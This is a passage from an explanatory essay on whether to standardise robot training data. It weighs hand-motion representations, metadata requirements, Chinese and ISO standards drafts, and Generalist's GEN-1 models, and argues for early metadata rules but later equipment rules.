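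A premature rule could also favour particular companies. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of describing human hands in their training data. A model that learned only wrist movements did poorly on all the tasks, fingertip positions gave mixed results, and the 22 joint angles of a commercial robot hand made by Sharpa worked best. *Open-HumanWAM* reduces the whole hand to a single number for how open it is, which is enough for a two-jawed gripper. A standard based on that number would discard the finger movements that makers of dexterous hands need, while one based on Sharpa's joints would require every other manufacturer to convert its data to a competitor's design. Generalist says GEN-1 now works with a broad range of robot hands, so a standard would have to accommodate a growing number of designs.

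Opponents can also point out that Generalist achieved its results without an industry standard. The company controls its own recording devices and can tell its suppliers what to collect, so it has in effect imposed a private standard. Its success shows that a rich company can do without a public standard, but is weak evidence that a small laboratory that has to combine recordings from ten sources could do the same. It also gives the largest Chinese collectors, which are already reluctant to share data, less reason to care whether their files match anyone else's.

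The ISO drafters, Liu and colleagues, want producers to describe their data but remain free to choose their own methods. The experiments give this approach considerable support. *Open-HumanWAM* obtained its gains from datasets with different conventions, which required only knowing, or working out, what those conventions were. If producers had to state each dataset's axes and camera position, developers could still convert the data to whichever reference point they eventually preferred.

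But metadata cannot supply measurements that nobody took, such as finger movements at a site that records only the wrist. Someone also has to decide which details are compulsory, and that decision reflects a view of what models need. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a task's goals and stages and a movement's geometry from the movement's dynamics, such as the load on an arm, friction and motor delays. Producers can state a task or a coordinate system in a few words, but friction and motor response are much harder to describe. Two robots with identical metadata may still behave differently when they grip a wet towel. *Physical AI* recommends choosing the conventions for describing these things for each model instead of treating them as universal.

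China can also revise its documents, especially guidance such as GB/Z 218.1, which makes an early mistake less risky. But a standards project can take a year or more, while Generalist went from GEN-0 to GEN-1.5 in nine months. Revising a standard also doesn't change data already recorded under it. When the Shanghai association's draft reversed the direction of one coordinate axis, recordings made under the 2024 text stayed as they were. A contract or city project that cites the old version may also continue to require it.

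Requiring every file to name the version of the standard it follows would prevent much of that damage, since software could then convert older recordings automatically. This would not help with a rule that told sites to buy a certain gripper or record at a certain rate, because those choices determine what the sensors capture, and correcting them means recording the data again. There is therefore a strong case for waiting to set rules on equipment and recording methods, but a weak one for waiting to require a short list of facts that a site already knows when it records.
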